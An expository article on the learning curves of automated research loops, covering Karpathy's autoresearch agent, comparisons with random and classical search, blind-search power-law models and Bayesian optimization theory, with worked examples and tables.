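# Learning curves of automated design and research loops

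## The design loop and its learning curve

A design loop is a repeated cycle of proposing a design, testing it, and using the result to choose the next. In an automated loop, machines carry out most or all of these steps. The design may be a chemical mixture that a robot prepares and measures, or a program that a language model rewrites and runs. A learning curve plots the loop's performance against the effort put into it. Most statements about the speed of automated research are statements about such a curve.

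In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch* (2026), a loop of this kind that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). An agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps to do things such as edit code and run experiments, tries to improve the training of a small language model. Only three files matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the small model and its whole training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

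In each cycle, the agent edits the training script, for example to change the learning rate or widen the network. It then trains a model for five minutes, whatever the edit, and measures the validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise, it restores the old script. One proposed and measured design is a trial, and a GPU runs about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred in a night. Every trial leaves an entry in the script's version history. Schmid (2026) notes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent reads this history when it plans the next edit.

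Because each trial trains for a fixed five minutes, trials are comparable even when edits change the model's size. The results also depend on the hardware, since a faster chip completes more training steps in that time, and Karpathy warns that scores from different hardware are not comparable.

Karpathy's best-known result came from a private version of the program, run on a 12-layer model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent made 700 trials in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy transferred them to a 24-layer model and entered it in his own speed contest. The contest measures "time to GPT-2", the hours that eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined set of 22 tests. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the contest log, he records an 11% fall, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and credits the agent with all the improvements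 behind it. Some of these corrected oversights in code that he had already tuned by hand. Schmid lists a missing multiplier that left the model's attention too diffuse, and embeddings without regularization, the usual guard against overfitting.

The 11% depends on Karpathy's choice to use the gain to shorten training. With the better script, the model learned more from each piece of text, so he cut training from 9.5 tokens (word fragments) per model parameter to 8.7, where the loss still just beat the previous record. Without that cut, the same edits would have lowered the loss, probably by a small percentage. When engineers at Red Hat (2026) left the public version running unattended for 198 trials, it kept 29 edits and improved the validation loss by 2.3%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19% improvement in 37 trials, but in the score of a model that expands search queries. These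 percentages measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the loops. In his announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy suggested comparing the research progress of different prompts and agents, which requires the whole curve.

### The horizontal axis

In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) defines a learning curve as the relationship between some quality of an action and the number of times it is repeated, when the conditions and goal stay the same. People also plot performance against hours, money or cumulative output, and the choice of horizontal axis can reverse the result of a comparison.

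SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch* gave the autoresearch agent 16 GPUs instead of one. (SkyPilot is a tool for running jobs on cloud machines.) The agent ran about 90 trials an hour instead of ten, and lowered the validation score from 1.003 to 0.974 within eight hours. A simulated search on one GPU needs 72 hours to get as far. The table compares the two searches on four axes, at SkyPilot's prices of roughly two dollars per GPU-hour.

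| Axis | One GPU (simulated) | 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | about 720 | about 700 valid, 910 submitted |
| Hours on the clock | 72 | 8 |
| GPU-hours | 72 | 128 |
| GPU cost | about $145 | about $260 |

The 16 GPUs are nine times faster in wall-clock time but use 1.8 times as much GPU time, as a reader on Hacker News pointed out, and the ratio in dollars is about the same. The one-GPU column is simulated, however, and opinions differ on how a real search would perform. SkyPilot argues that an agent limited to one trial at a time searches greedily and misses combinations of changes that a batch of a dozen would reveal. Another reader objected that a sequential searcher can always run the same batch one trial at a time, and that seeing each result before choosing the next trial should save trials if the agent reasons well.

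Failed trials complicate the count further. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours each on the autoresearch task. A trial that ran out of memory crashed in under 30 seconds, while a successful one took five minutes. Random search, which failed 56% of the time, therefore ran 568 trials, while a classical method called TPE ran 317. A crash takes up as much space as a full training session when results are plotted by trial, but almost none when they are plotted by time. Ferreira and colleagues also excluded the time language models took to produce proposals, which favors slower models.

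A learning curve also shows how quickly a loop reaches its final score. One task in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such loops, is to cut a model's training time. Four agent systems, all using the same language model, got down to 270 seconds, one after 12 trials and the others after 39, 50 and 99. Their final scores are tied to within the benchmark's precision, since it checks training time only at 30-second steps.

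### Why the best-so-far score rises anyway

Most of these curves plot the best-so-far score, the highest reached up to a given point in a run (or the lowest, where lower is better). A run is one search, from the starting design to the end of the budget. The best-so-far score never gets worse, and it usually improves even if the loop learns nothing.

Karpathy once trained the same model seven times with the same settings. His leaderboard log lists the GPT-2 test scores in this order: 0.2537, 0.2584, 0.2549, 0.2568, 0.2573, 0.2677 and 0.2512. Someone who mistook these runs for seven different designs would draw a best-so-far curve that rises at the second trial and again at the sixth, to a level well above the average of 0.2571.

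Variety among designs has a similar effect. Random search ignores earlier results when it picks a design, but its best score in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues still improved, from 0.991 to an average of 0.987. When trials are independent draws from one distribution, the nth has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, and over 700 trials these chances add up to about seven records. If costs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the lowest of t draws averages 1/(1 + t). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) use this result in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* as a step in explaining why blind trial and error produces power laws.

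So a rising curve has to be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence of learning, and the obvious baseline is random search on the same task. TPE, which keeps a statistical record of where good settings lie, reached 0.977 in the same 24 hours, nearly four times the improvement from random search. In the Hacker News thread, Karpathy argued that autoresearch is more than parameter tuning because the agent learns along the way and can change the code arbitrarily. The comparison only partly supports him. An agent free to rewrite the code reached 0.981, better than random search, but the same language model did worse, at 0.990, when it could only choose values for 14 settings. Even the 0.981 result may be due more to what the model already knew about training networks than to anything it learned from the trials.

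### Four common shapes

Four formulas describe most of the curves in this field. Here y is performance (higher is better), n is the number of trials, y₀ is the starting level and y∞ is the limit. The other letters are fitted constants.

| Shape | Formula | Pattern of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y(n) = y∞ − (y∞ − y₀)·e^(−γn) | Each trial closes the same fraction of the remaining gap |
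| Power law | y(n) = y∞ − A·n^(−α) | Each doubling of n shrinks the gap by the same percentage |
| Logistic | y(n) = y₀·y∞ / [y₀ + (y∞ − y₀)·e^(−γn)] | Slow start, fastest at half the limit, slow finish |
| Log-linear | y(n) = a + b·log₂ n | Each doubling of n adds the same amount, b |

The log-linear form has no limit, so it can describe a bounded score for only part of a run. Researchers have fitted agents' scores over hours of work with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis.

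Short records are seldom enough to tell these shapes apart. Suppose two loops each have 50 points left to gain after ten trials. One halves its remaining gap every ten trials (exponential), and the other halves it each time the number of trials doubles (power law). After 20 trials both have 25 points left. By trial 40 the exponential loop has about 6 points left and the power-law loop has 12.5, and by trial 80 they have about 0.4 and 6. An experimenter who stopped at trial 20 could not have told the two curves apart, even though their forecasts for trial 80 differ by a factor of 16.

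The SkyPilot run can be used to test the log-linear form. Its validation score improved from 0.981 after 200 trials to 0.977 after 420 and 0.974 after 700, close to a steady gain of 0.004 per doubling. Extending that line to trial 910 predicts a further gain of about 0.0015, but SkyPilot reports less than 0.0001. Part of the late improvement may also have come from hardware, because the agent had moved its confirmation trials to a faster type of GPU, on which identical designs scored about 0.005 better. Novikov's condition of constant circumstances is meant to exclude changes of this kind.

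Novikov gives two more reasons for caution in interpreting a learning curve's shape. First, scoring each attempt only as right or wrong against an arbitrary cutoff can by itself turn an exponential curve into a logistic one. Second, he argues that the shape depends mainly on the task and only secondarily on the learner. In his model, situations that all occur equally often produce an exponential curve, while a long tail of rare situations produces a power law.

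Power laws were first used in industry to describe aircraft production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labor per aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. The cost per unit is c(q) = c₁·q^(−α), where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and q is the number built so far. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), which is called the progress ratio, so a lower ratio means faster improvement. McNerney and colleagues give 80% as a typical value, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32. At that ratio, the 200th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 100th, the 400th costs 64% as much and the 800th 51%. Each doubling saves the same fraction but takes more aircraft, from 100 for the first of these steps to 400 for the last.

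The same factory's curve looks different when plotted against calendar time. If output is steady, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, so progress appears to slow. If cumulative output grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially with time, and nobody can tell from those data alone whether production or the passage of time is causing the fall. The power law itself is also open to dispute. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined for the RAND Corporation whether a straight line on logarithmic grids describes aircraft costs accurately. McNerney and colleagues concede that analysts have sometimes assumed the law rather than observed it.

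### Three rates of improvement

People who write about automated research quote at least three different rates, and the figures around autoresearch supply an example of each.

The rate within a run describes one loop with one agent on one task, such as the 11% that Karpathy's agent gained in two days. Compounding that figure would be a mistake, because 11% every two days would make training more than a billion times faster within a year. The next round of autoresearch took the record from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, after Karpathy told the agent to draw ideas from another project, modded-nanogpt.

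A whole technology improves over years and for many reasons. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy beat its score for $73, and in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* he calculates that the cost has fallen each year to about 40% of the year before, thanks to better chips, software, algorithms and data. On that trend, the 11% improvement from two days of autoresearch equals about six and a half weeks of progress. People made a larger improvement in the same season. In early March 2026, a change of dataset discovered by an outside contributor cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to the record table in *nanochat*, Karpathy's training code. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because it may edit only one file and the data lie outside it.

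To measure the rate between generations of models, one keeps the loop and the task fixed, replaces the agent's language model with a later one, and sees how much further the loop gets. Ferreira and colleagues did something close to this with the code-editing agent. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the agent ended where it started, at 0.991. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 0.981, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, reached 0.977. But these models differ in size and maker as much as in generation, and each result averages only three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model overall, also did no better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

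Gains within a run do not automatically speed up improvement from one generation to the next. As Kahn points out, the agent in autoresearch tunes a much smaller and less sophisticated model than the one that drives it, so 700 trials left the agent's own model unchanged. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to connect the two kinds of improvement by having swarms of agents tune small models and then promoting the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones.

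## Improvement by trial and error without learning

A search that retains only the best design from its past trials can still produce the same kind of learning curve as an aircraft factory. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) derived the power law for unit costs from random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. He objected that earlier theories either were inconsistent with the main facts or assumed what they were meant to explain.

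### One component

Take a product with a single component, whose cost lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 1. In each trial an engineer draws a new cost uniformly at random, adopts it if it is lower than the present cost, and otherwise discards it. After t trials the cost is therefore the lowest of t independent draws. It exceeds a level x only if every draw does, which has probability (1 − x)^t. The expected cost is the area under that probability curve:

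E[c(t)] = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t)

The expected cost is 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. When the number of trials is large, the expected cost falls as a power law with exponent 1, so doubling the number of trials halves it.

McNerney and colleagues give an intuitive reason for the power law. When the cost is c, a new draw beats it with probability c, and a draw that does so averages c/2. A success therefore halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is. Successes at a steady rate would make the cost fall exponentially, but the wait for the next one averages 1/c trials, which is 2 trials at a cost of 0.5 and 100 trials at a cost of 0.01. Because each success shrinks the cost and lengthens the next wait by constant factors on average, the cost follows a power law. Multiplying the chance of success by the average gain gives dc/dt = −c²/2, whose solution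 falls as 2/t. This curve has the right shape but is twice too high, because the shortcut squares the average cost, whereas the exact calculation uses the average of the squared cost, which is about twice as large.

The uniform distribution is a special case. Long-run improvement depends only on how thinly possible designs are spread near the best one. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ when c is small, the expected cost eventually falls as t^(−1/γ). The exponent γ measures how hard the component is to improve. Halving the cost halves the chance of the next success when γ = 1, and cuts it to an eighth when γ = 3. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) restates Muth's general formula with a floor below which no design can go. Only the gap above the floor follows the power law, so the cost itself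 levels off, consistent with Muth's remark that cost reduction eventually ceases.

The search must keep good designs somehow, though a very short memory may be enough. In Yin and colleagues' model, an attempt has many components, such as the budget and the data plan of a grant application. For each component, the applicant either writes a new version of random quality or reuses the best version from the last k attempts. The better that version is, the less likely the applicant is to write a new one. The average quality of attempts never improves if k = 0, and follows a power law if memory is unlimited. Above a threshold value of k, remembering more attempts no longer changes the power law's exponent. For instance, if the chance of a rewrite equals the square root of the room left for improvement, remembering the last three attempts is enough.

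Natural selection also combines random variation with retention. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Wiser and colleagues tracked the fitness of *Escherichia coli* bacteria over 50,000 generations in the laboratory. Gains slowed throughout, and a power law fitted them much better than a curve with an upper limit.

### Interacting components

Most designs have many parts, and changing one part often disturbs others. McNerney and colleagues represent a design as n components whose costs add up to the total cost. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room. A factory might do this step first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. A grid called a design structure matrix records which components each change affects. In the simplest case, every change affects d components, including the one the engineer set out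 to change.

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find the cluster of d components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Adopt all the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's present total. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

Because the last step accepts or rejects all the new costs together, a large saving on one component is lost if the others in the cluster get worse by more. Several draws have to be low at once, which becomes much less likely as the cluster size d grows. Suppose each component can cost anything from 0 to 1 and those in the cluster now average 0.1. With uniform draws, the chance that d new costs add up to less than the present total C is C^d/d!, provided C is at most 1. That is 1 in 10 for a cluster of one, about 1 in 220 for a cluster of three (0.3³/6), and about 1 in 15,000 for a cluster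 of six.

More generally, the chance of success falls in proportion to c^(γd), and the size of a successful cut is proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives

dc/dt ≈ −K·c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. The cost therefore ends up falling as t^(−1/(γd)), and halving it takes 2^(γd) times as many trials.

| γd | Trials needed to halve the cost | Trials needed to cut it to a tenth | Progress ratio |
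|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many | 79% |
| 6 | 64 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many | 89% |

A search that has made 100 trials can thus halve its cost by trial 200 if γd = 1, but only by trial 6,400 if γd = 6. Adding components only prolongs a flat stretch at the start and leaves the exponent unchanged. That stretch resembles the slow starts that Muth also wanted to explain.

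At γd = 3 the progress ratio is close to the 80% typical of industry. This is weak evidence for the model, because γ is hard to measure separately, and a simple design with components that are hard to improve can have the same γd as a complex design with easy ones. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the role of interactions more directly, in 27 areas of technology whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Design structure matrices were too scarce to use, so they counted how often patents used six words that tend to signal a conflict between parts. The inverse of this count correlated with the rate of improvement at +0.56 (p = 0.002). This is the predicted direction, but the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation. The test also measured improvement per year, not per attempt, so an area where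 people make more attempts would look like one with fewer interactions.

### Bottlenecks and staircases

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component's cost can fall when the engineer changes that component or another one whose cluster includes it. In the long run, the component's rate of improvement depends on the smallest of these clusters, which is the easiest to improve. But the design as a whole can improve no faster than its slowest component. McNerney and colleagues therefore find the size of the smallest cluster that can improve each component, and define the design complexity d* as the largest of these sizes. The exponent becomes 1/(γd*).

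A highly connected component becomes a bottleneck only when it cannot also be improved by a change elsewhere with a small cluster. In one simulated design with seven components, one component could improve only through clusters of at least four, while the next slowest could improve through a cluster of two. As the other components became cheap, the bottleneck came to make up most of the remaining cost. Improvements to it were rare, but each could remove a large part of the total cost, so the total stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. In another design, four components tied as the slowest. Their drops averaged out, so the total fell fairly steadily.

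The search procedure was the same in both designs. When one component dominates the cost, blind trial and error produces both plateaus and sudden jumps. A plateau in a single run is therefore poor evidence that a search has run out of improvements, and a sudden jump after a plateau is poor evidence of an insight.

### How many improvements to expect by chance

Another way to look for learning is to count how often a run sets a new best score. If the trials are independent draws, the kth trial sets a record with probability 1/k. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) gives the average number of records in N independent trials, counting the first trial, as about ln N + 0.577, with a variance of about ln N + 0.577 − π²/6. Neither depends on the shape of the distribution. For 700 trials, the average is about seven and the standard deviation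 is 2.3, so anything from 3 to 11 records would be unremarkable. Half of the expected records fall within the first 20 trials, and the last 350 trials add only 0.7 on average.

If edits have no effect and scores differ only through noise, as in Karpathy's seven identical runs, a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will still keep about six useless edits out of 700. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 trials, and the unattended run at Red Hat kept 29 edits out of 198, where noise alone would account for about five. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of these edits.

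That does not show that either loop learned from its results. An autoresearch agent edits the best script so far, and the edited script keeps most of that script's quality. The edited script's chance of setting a record depends on the edit and on how much room for improvement remains, and it need not fall as 1/k.

The simplest mathematical version of such a search is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which makes one random change to the current design per trial and keeps the better of the two designs. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) analyzes the case in which performance depends only on the distance to the best design. The chance that a trial improves the design then depends on the ratio of the step size to that distance. Very small steps succeed almost half the time but improve the design very little. A long-standing remedy, the one-fifth rule, lengthens the steps when more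 than a fifth of trials succeed and shortens them when fewer do. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the error under this rule falls exponentially and the long-run success rate stays below one in five. At a rate of 15%, 700 trials would produce 105 improvements, although the search stores only its current design and step size.

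A search that edits the current best design and accepts only single changes that help will stop at the first design that no single change can improve, even if much better designs exist. *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (2015) cites a result for the extreme case in which neighboring designs have unrelated scores. In that case, a random uphill walk over designs with L on-off choices takes on the order of ln L steps before it gets stuck, and ln L is only about seven for a thousand choices. Depending on the problem, blind editing may set far more records than independent draws or stop after a handful. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions could change if trials started from the current design, and they expect an intelligent designer to do better than their model.

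### Different mechanisms with the same curve

Novikov arrives at the power law without any search for better designs. His learner meets one situation at a time and, in the basic version, masters each one the first time it occurs. The level of learning is the probability that the next situation is one already mastered. If situation k occurs with probability pₖ, the unmastered share after t encounters averages

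x(t) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^t

With 100 equally common situations, the unmastered share after t encounters is 0.99^t. This is an exponential curve, which falls to 37% after 100 encounters, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. If the situations instead differ in frequency, with pₖ proportional to k^(−(1+β)), a few are common and many are rare. The learner soon masters the common ones, but the rest take longer and longer to turn up, and the unmastered share falls as t^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 1/2 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the share takes eight times as many encounters. Blind search with γd = 3 has the same exponent.

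Novikov holds that a curve's shape depends mainly on the task, because the learner is identical in both cases. Under his equations, however, the shape can also depend on the learner. If all situations are equally common but the chance of mastering a new one varies with the level already reached, the same environment can yield an exponential, a logistic or a power-law curve, depending on how that chance varies. In the power-law case, the unmastered share x obeys dx/dt = −η·x^(1+a), where η and a are constants. With a = γd, this is the equation that McNerney and colleagues derived for blind search. Whether the task is the main influence therefore depends on which of these conditions is more common in practice, and Novikov presents his view as a claim to test.

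Averaging can also produce a power law. If many learners each follow an exponential curve, and their rates vary according to a gamma distribution, their average follows a power law. An experimenter who plots only the mean of many runs could therefore find a power law that describes none of them. The curves from these mechanisms differ so little over ordinary ranges that Novikov considers it practically impossible to tell them apart from data. Nobody can infer from a power law alone whether a loop is learning or how it works.

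A power law can closely fit the best-so-far score even without learning. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 training experiments that two language-model agents ran over 27 days to build a detector of collisions in dashcam video. For the 3,003 experiments after the last software bug was fixed, a power law explained 93% of the variation in the best-so-far score. Li then shuffled these experiments, which removes any effect of learning on their order. The power law still explained 81% of the variation on average, and about one shuffle in twenty fitted as well as the real order.

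The fitted exponent was also a poor guide to which search did better. After 50 trials, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect) and random search 0.965, although the exponent was 0.11 for the agents and 0.77 for random search, which was based on 172 designs that Li drew at random and trained from scratch. The higher exponent means that random search approached its own limit faster, but its fitted limit was lower. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li reports as the best result of the whole campaign, so the gap between the two searches is more reliable than the scores themselves. The gap may also come from the models' prior knowledge of video and neural networks, since the comparison did not test the agents without access to earlier results.

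One way to separate the effect of feedback from that of prior knowledge is to keep the language model but withhold the results of earlier attempts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) did this on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. They compared ShinkaEvolve, which shows a language model selected earlier programs and asks for better ones, with independent sampling, in which the model never sees an earlier program. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A variant that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts could change in a repeat. Even so, the use of scores may contribute little to a rising curve from such a system.

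The choice of search space mattered more on one of these problems, where the aim was to lower a bound. All three methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to include a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. In Muth's model, this corresponds to people lowering the floor that each search could reach.

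In Novikov's model, a situation is either mastered or not, and mastering one has no effect on the others. The model therefore leaves out transfer, interference and generalization, which is a limit that matters for design loops in particular. A chemist who finds that a mixture fails at high temperature will expect similar mixtures to fail too, and can skip them. In the model, each of those mixtures would have to come up and be mastered separately.

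## How measured results guide the next experiment

A chemist who skips mixtures similar to one that failed is using one result to predict many others. Bayesian optimization makes such predictions with a statistical model. Most robotic laboratories use it to choose their next experiment, and *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "algorithm of choice" for many optimization tasks in chemistry. After a few initial experiments spread over the design space, the loop repeats four steps.

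1. Fit a surrogate model, which is a statistical model of how the result depends on the design, to all the results so far.
2. Predict the result of each untested design, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Score each untested design with an acquisition rule, a formula that combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number.
4. Run the experiment with the highest score and add its result to the data.

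### Predicting untested designs

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It treats the results of any set of designs as jointly normal random variables, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly each pair is correlated. The more alike two designs are, the higher the correlation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the predicted mean μ and variance s² for an untested design x as

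μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here y lists the measured results as deviations from the overall average, k(x) lists the covariance of x with each tested design, K contains the covariances among the tested designs, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of past results.

Suppose a reaction's yield averages 50% across all temperatures, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the kernel gives two temperatures D degrees apart a correlation of e^(−D²/200). One noise-free experiment at 80 °C yields 65%. The formulas then give these predictions:

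| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 65% | 0 |
| 90 °C | 59.1% | 8.0 |
| 100 °C | 52.0% | 9.9 |
| 110 °C | 50.2% | 10.0 |

Ten degrees from the experiment, the prediction shifts by about 60% of the difference between the measured and predicted results. Thirty degrees away, it barely changes. The variance formula does not contain the measured results, y, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the experiments were run. Most loops also re-estimate the kernel as results come in. The kernel has a separate length scale for each variable, so the fit may show that yield changes over ten degrees of temperature but hardly at all with stirring speed.

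### Choosing what to test

The simplest acquisition rule is to test the design with the highest predicted mean, but Srinivas and colleagues call this too greedy because the search tends to get stuck on a minor peak near its first good results. Always testing the most uncertain design instead uses experiments to map regions that are probably poor.

Expected improvement is a compromise that Močkus proposed in 1974. It is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, y*, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

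EI(x) = (μ − y*)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which here equals the chance that the design beats y*. φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. With a best result of 0.82, two candidates compare as follows:

| Prediction | z | Chance of beating 0.82 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 ± 0.05 | −0.4 | 34% | −0.02 × 0.345 + 0.05 × 0.368 ≈ 0.012 |
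| 0.70 ± 0.20 | −0.6 | 27% | −0.12 × 0.274 + 0.20 × 0.333 ≈ 0.034 |

The loop tests the second candidate, although it has a lower prediction than the first and is less likely to beat the record of 0.82. If it does beat the record, the expected margin is 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the first. If it scores lower than predicted, the refitted model will also lower its predictions for similar candidates, and the loop will test candidates less like it.

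Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, scores each design as μ + √β·s, where β sets the weight on uncertainty. It picks the second candidate whenever √β is above two-thirds. Both rules look only one step ahead. Bull (2011) points out in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that expected improvement is the best choice only if the experimenter will stop after the next trial.

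### Regret and convergence guarantees

Theorists measure such a search by its regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one obtained. Simple regret uses the best result so far, so it is the remaining distance between a best-so-far curve and its limit. Cumulative regret, R_T, adds up the gaps of all T trials. If the average regret, R_T/T, shrinks to zero, so does the simple regret, because the best trial is at least as good as the average one.

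For the upper-confidence-bound rule, Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

R_T ≤ √(C·T·β_T·γ_T)

where C depends on the noise and γ_T is the most information that any T measurements could give about the unknown function. The argument starts from confidence bands wide enough to contain the function everywhere. A trial can then fall short of the optimum by at most 2√β·s, so a very bad trial can happen only where the uncertainty was large. But measuring there reduces the uncertainty, and γ_T limits how often this can happen.

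The smoother the function, the more each result reveals about nearby points, and the more slowly γ_T grows. For the very smooth kernel in the temperature example, cumulative regret grows no faster than about √(T·(log T)^(d+1)), where d is the number of variables. Srinivas and colleagues describe this dependence on dimension as surprisingly weak, since d appears only in the exponent of a logarithm. That is true in the long run, but it is little help to a laboratory that can run only a hundred experiments. If constants are left out, the bound on average regret does not settle below one standard deviation of the function until about trial 90 with two variables, and about trial two billion with six.

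An upper bound can be far above what happens in practice. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their own tests on simulated functions when they divided the theorem's recommended β by five, which made the search less cautious than the theorem requires.

Bull studied expected improvement without measurement noise, and his proof of the best possible rate shows why dimension matters so much. If a d-dimensional design space is divided into 2n equal cells, n trials leave at least half of them untested, and any untested cell could contain a narrow peak. The cells' width shrinks only as n^(−1/d), because halving it takes 2^d times as many cells. A peak of that width must be lower if the function is smoother. If ν measures smoothness, the peak can be about n^(−ν/d) high, and no method can guarantee a smaller regret.

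Bull proved that expected improvement reaches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, for rough functions (ν up to 1). For smoother functions, he could guarantee only n^(−1/d). The table shows the factor by which the number of trials must grow to halve each bound.

| Variables | Expected improvement, n^(−1/d) | Best possible guarantee for ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.3 |
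| 6 | 64 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 256 |

Bull closed most of this gap by choosing a small, fixed share of the trials at random.

These rates hold if the kernel is fixed in advance. When the loop estimates the kernel's scale from its own results in the standard way, there are smooth functions on which expected improvement almost never finds the optimum, however long it runs. The function in Bull's example has flat stretches, and the estimated scale of variation keeps shrinking, so the model becomes overconfident and the search stays away from the region that contains the optimum. Making a share of the trials random also prevents this.

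Learning from results also doesn't improve the best possible worst-case rate of convergence, because a grid of trials laid out in advance, with a smooth curve fitted through the results, already achieves it. Bull calls such a grid clearly poor on average, and suggests that the time a search takes to find the region containing the best result may matter more than its eventual rate of convergence.

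Noise slows the search further, since the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, put the regret at roughly 1/√t after t noisy trials, so halving the regret takes four times as many trials. They proved that without noise, and under extra assumptions about the function, the regret eventually falls almost exponentially with high probability. This doesn't conflict with Bull's slower rate, which is for the worst function of a given smoothness. Theory for expected improvement with noisy measurements is less complete, and Petra (2025), in *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, still found clear gaps in it.

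### The case against relying on it

The chemical engineer Nick Sahinidis argues that autonomous laboratories depend "almost exclusively" on Bayesian optimization, a method that suits only smooth problems with few variables. *Data-driven Optimization* (Sahinidis, 2026) compared 42 optimization programs on 502 problems with between one and 300 variables. Within 2,500 trials, Bayesian optimization solved about 9% of the problems, while BAM, a program that divides the design space into regions, solved 81%.

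The theory gives good reason to expect trouble with many variables, but the comparison is weaker evidence about laboratories than these figures suggest. Sahinidis wrote the *BAM User Manual* (2026) and has an interest in the result. The 502 problems also appear to be a collection that The Optimization Firm, BAM's publisher, routinely uses to develop the program. All the problems in that collection are continuous and free of noise, so they don't test two weaknesses of Bayesian optimization that Sahinidis names, noisy measurements and mixed-integer choices. Few physical campaigns can run 2,500 experiments.

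Versions of Bayesian optimization also differ too much in performance for a single figure to represent them all. One version, TuRBO, handles many variables by searching a small region that grows after successes and shrinks after failures. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), it scored 0.66 at tuning databases, compared with 0.53 for a standard Gaussian-process search. Sahinidis also reports using a different kind of optimizer in a real campaign on solar cells with six process variables. More such trials would test his claim better than the benchmark does.

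### Language-model agents as searchers

A language-model agent chooses designs from what it learned in training and from a written history of the run. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) notes that a surrogate model revises its predictions with every result, while a language model's weights stay fixed and results can affect it only as text in its prompt. None of the theorems above covers such an agent, because it follows no fixed acquisition rule and nothing ensures that the results influence its proposals.

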